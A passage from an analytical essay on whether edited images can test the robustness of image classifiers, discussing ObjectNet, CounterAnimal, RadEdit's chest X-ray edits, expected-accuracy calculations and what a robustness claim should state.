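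Evidence on unedited generated images is mixed too. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* found that they barely affected accuracy. But when Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures from plain class names, a ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of them. Prompts with invented words learned from ImageNet photographs raised this to 74%, still below the roughly 80% that a ResNet-50 scores on ImageNet itself.

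Image generators leave traces that a network can learn. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on images from Flux.2 Dev scored about 30 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, while those trained on Qwen's images scored 54.9. The researchers conclude that the detectors overfitted to artefacts that real images lack. This suggests that the choice of editor matters, but it is only indirect evidence about testing on edited images, because a model trained on photographs has had no reason to rely on those artefacts.

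A better check would use pairs of real photographs. ACDC, a collection of driving scenes, matches each bad-weather picture with a view of the same place in normal conditions, as *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) notes. A tester could edit the weather into the normal view, run the model on all three pictures, and calculate

transfer ratio = (A_normal − A_real) / (A_normal − A_edited)

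where A is accuracy on each kind of picture. If accuracy is 90% in normal conditions, 82% with edited snow and 78% in real snow, the ratio is 12/8, or 1.5, and the edited test finds only two thirds of the real loss. Ruck and colleagues edited clear-day pictures from ACDC, but they studied how realistic the results looked and did not test a driving model on them. They do cite earlier work in which rendered snow and fog lowered object detection about as much as real weather.

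### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

Even if edited images can't predict a model's exact accuracy in use, they might still show which model is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compares models' results on older kinds of synthetic change with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Corruption robustness therefore explains only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness.

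That result is weaker evidence against synthetic tests than it may seem. ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and the best of the more accurate models gained only about two points of effective robustness on it, so there was little variation to predict. The corruption score also averaged many operations. Some, such as brightness changes, were more closely related to the natural shifts, though training on brightness changes did not make models much more robust to those shifts.

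Robustness carried over better when the natural change resembled the synthetic one. Models trained against tiny adversarial changes had 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of nearly identical video frames, but they were less accurate overall, so an ordinary model was still the better choice. On ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions, a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix gained 11.2 points. None of these synthetic changes came from a modern image editor. An edited beach looks much more like a real beach than added noise does, so edited images may predict natural robustness better, but the 2020 results cannot confirm that.

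Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared segmentation models on synthetic corruptions and on ACDC's real weather. They found a strong correlation in mean performance and recommend synthetic corruptions for robustness tests. This is compatible with the weak correlations of 2020 because the two studies measure different things. Generally better models do better on both kinds of image, which produces a strong correlation in performance even if no specific robustness carries over. The newer result can help a developer choose a model for bad weather, but it gives much less support to the claim that a training method that helps in synthetic fog will also help in real fog.

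### Natural photographs with unusual conditions

Tests on natural photographs do not depend on how a model responds to edits. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph each household object in one of four rooms, from one of three viewpoints and in one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. The final set has 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared classes, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, and a ResNet-152 got 29% right.

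The researchers attribute much of this loss to the conditions they varied. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, which creates a gap even when the conditions make no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error for one room is about 7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. For three viewpoints, it could produce a gap of about 10. The same problem affects their finding that accuracy mostly recovers when only the better conditions are kept.

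ObjectNet is therefore strong evidence that ImageNet accuracy overstates how well a classifier will do in people's homes, but it is weak evidence about how much each condition contributes to the gap.

CounterAnimal applies a similar idea to backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they chose one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all 45 animals, its accuracy was 67.1% on the first set of backgrounds and 37.0% on the second.

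Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet did too, but they usually lost less. The researchers conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. Part of the difference disappears when we compare models that are equally accurate on the usual backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| CLIP model (training data) | Usual | Unusual | ImageNet model | Usual | Unusual |
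|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 80.4 | 64.2 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4 | 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 72.9 | 48.7 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |

In the first two pairs, the models do about equally well on the unusual backgrounds. The largest difference, 7.4 points, involves a CLIP model with the same design as the one that sorted the photographs, which suggests that the sorting contributed to the difference.

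Two later papers question whether the background causes these failures. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that most of one CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar classes, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps. Bears photographed on grass may be further away or in different poses than bears on snow. To isolate the effect of the background, a tester could edit the snow photos to put the same bears on grass, then check whether accuracy falls by about as much as it does between the original snow and grass photos.

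### Removing the disease from a chest X-ray

Edited images give the clearest evidence when the tester knows how the model will be used and suspects a particular shortcut. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested models that look for disease in chest X-rays. Its edits removed the disease but kept the detail that a model might be using as a shortcut. This changed the right answer from "disease" to "no disease", whereas most edits in robustness tests preserve the label.

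One model had learned to detect COVID-19 from X-rays whose positives all came from one source and whose negatives all came from another. The suspected shortcuts were signs of the source, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The other model had to detect pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so drains in the training data nearly always appeared with the disease, and only 1% of the images showed a drain without it.

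An ordinary image-editing model may have learned the same association. When LANCE's editing method removed a pneumothorax, it also removed the drain. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. It applies the instruction only inside an "edit" mask around the disease and restores the original inside a "keep" mask around the drain. The rest of the picture may change slightly, which avoids visible seams.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model for each task on data meant to discourage the shortcut. The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over five training runs.

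| Task and training | Ordinary test images | Edited images without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 2.1 |
| COVID-19, all from one source | 74.4 ± 3.0 | 76.0 ± 7.7 |
| Pneumothorax, drains mostly accompany the disease | 93.3 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 3.7 |
| Pneumothorax, other data and training to outline drains | 93.7 ± 1.3 | 81.7 ± 7.1 |

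The COVID-19 model with 99.1% accuracy was almost useless once the disease and the source were no longer correlated. The two pneumothorax models perform nearly equally on ordinary test images but differ by 64 points on the edited ones.

The second model in each pair also helps check the edits. If the editor had left much of the disease behind, or had added artefacts that look like disease, these second models should have failed badly too. This check is weaker than a control edit, since models can react differently to the same artefact. But earlier work on real X-rays found the same weakness to chest drains, so edited images are not the only evidence for the conclusion. The test set contained only 16 real images of a drain without a pneumothorax, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 34 points. The 628 edited images reduce the margin to 5.4 points.

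A poor image editor can make a model look worse than it is. In a further experiment, the researchers edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then scored a segmentation model against the original lung outlines. The model's Dice score, which measures overlap with those outlines, was 95.5 on the original images, 93.9 after edits with RadEdit and 78.9 after edits with LANCE. LANCE had moved the borders of the lungs, so most of the drop in its images came from the editor rather than the model.

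### Calculating expected accuracy

Suppose a hospital is choosing between the two pneumothorax models. If a share f of its X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax, each model's expected accuracy is the weighted sum used earlier, (1 − f) × A_rest + f × A_drain, where A_drain is its accuracy on those X-rays and A_rest is its accuracy on all others. After removing the 1% of difficult images from the ordinary test results, A_rest is about 94.1% for the model that relies on drains and 93.8% for the other.

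A_drain is less certain. For the model that relies on drains, accuracy on the edited images is 17.9%. Subtracting two standard deviations of the variation between training runs gives a low estimate of 10.5%. The high estimate comes from the more robust model, which lost about 12 points on the same edits. If artefacts caused that whole loss and affected both models equally, the first model's true accuracy would be about 30%. The same reasoning gives the more robust model a range of 67.5% to 93.8%.

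X-rays showing a drain without a pneumothorax might make up 0.5 to 2% of all the hospital's chest X-rays, but 20 to 40% of those taken to check whether treatment has worked. These frequencies are invented.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Expected on all chest X-rays | Expected on follow-up X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on drains | 93.3% | 92.4 to 93.8% | 61 to 81% |
| More robust | 93.7% | 93.3 to 93.8% | 83 to 94% |

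For general use, the edited test barely changes the choice. For follow-up, the ranges don't overlap, and the hospital should clearly prefer the more robust model. (Most of the other follow-up X-rays would show both a drain and the disease, where the shortcut gives the right answer. If the first model got all of those right, its range would rise by about four points, and the two ranges would overlap slightly.)

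The calculation also shows that the follow-up frequency is worth measuring next. For the model that relies on drains, changing this frequency from 20% to 40% moves expected accuracy by 15 points, whereas the uncertainty in A_drain moves it by only 6 points at a frequency of 30%. Checking 300 of the hospital's own follow-up X-rays would establish the frequency to within about 5 points, and would probably help more than making thousands more edits.

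### Reasons to discount a failure

Some failures on edited images may not be faults. Context is real evidence, and a model can be right to use it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1% when no baby was in the picture. A baby does make it more likely that a small plastic object is a pacifier. If the object and the context provide separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives

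odds of a pacifier = prior odds × evidence from the object × evidence from the context

Suppose the prior odds that a blurred object is a pacifier are even, and it is twice as likely to look the way it does if it is one. The odds are then 2 to 1. If the presence of a baby multiplies them by 20, they become 40 to 1. If the absence of a baby divides them by 20, they become 1 to 10, and it is rational to reject "pacifier". But if the object is clear enough to give odds of 1,000 to 1, the odds without a baby are still 50 to 1. So to test whether a model relies too much on context, a tester should look at its errors on large, clear objects.

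A cue that predicts the label in the training data must also predict it where the model is used. In the COVID-19 training data, the source of an X-ray predicted the label almost perfectly, but it is no help in a hospital where every X-ray comes from the same source. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified version of CLIP's training. If the background is a less noisy cue than the object and nearly always agrees with the label, the trained model makes many errors when the background and label disagree. Relying on the background makes sense given those training data, but the model will still fail wherever that association doesn't hold.

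Rare changes often have little effect on average accuracy, as the figures for all chest X-rays show, but they can still matter if the errors they cause are more harmful than others. When 1% of X-rays show a drain but no disease, the model that relies on drains makes about 8 errors on those X-rays and 59 on the rest, per 1,000 X-rays overall. If each of the 8 does ten times as much harm as each of the 59, they account for more than half of the total harm.

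A change that is rare on average may also be common for one class or one user. For example, someone who sorts product photographs for a baby shop will see many pacifiers without babies. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) finds that models depend on context much more for some classes than for others, and that different models tend to have trouble with the same classes (the average correlation between pairs of models is 0.69). It recommends examining the classes a model will be used for.

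People make mistakes on unusual pictures too, so a comparison with human vision shouldn't require a model to be perfect. On ObjectNet, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy, and their consistent errors mostly involved unusual examples or viewpoints that hid an object's shape. Their task differed somewhat from the classifiers' task, but a human error rate of about 5% cannot explain why a ResNet-152 got only 29% right. A fair test would compare how much people's accuracy and the model's accuracy fall on the same edits. When a use has a fixed requirement, though, the model must meet it however well people do. If a car must detect pedestrians in fog, a detector that misses too many is unsuitable even if a driver would miss them as well.

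### What a robustness claim must state

"Robust to weather" is too vague to check. A more useful format appears in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, which keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which a detector meets a fixed requirement. A reader can compare such a map with the conditions on a particular road. A sound claim based on edited images should state:

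- the exact model, its intended use and the accuracy it must reach there;
- the classes tested and the source of the original photographs;
- each change and its range of strengths, with example pictures at both ends;
- the editor, and whether the tester averaged over edits or searched for the hardest ones;
- the share of wrong labels in a checked sample, and the size of that sample;
- accuracy on the originals, control edits and edited images, with a margin of error for the paired difference;
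- any comparison with real photographs of the same condition, or a plain statement that there was none;
- the assumed frequencies and costs, and where they came from;
- the expected accuracy in use, as a range;
- the relevant conditions and combinations that nobody tested.
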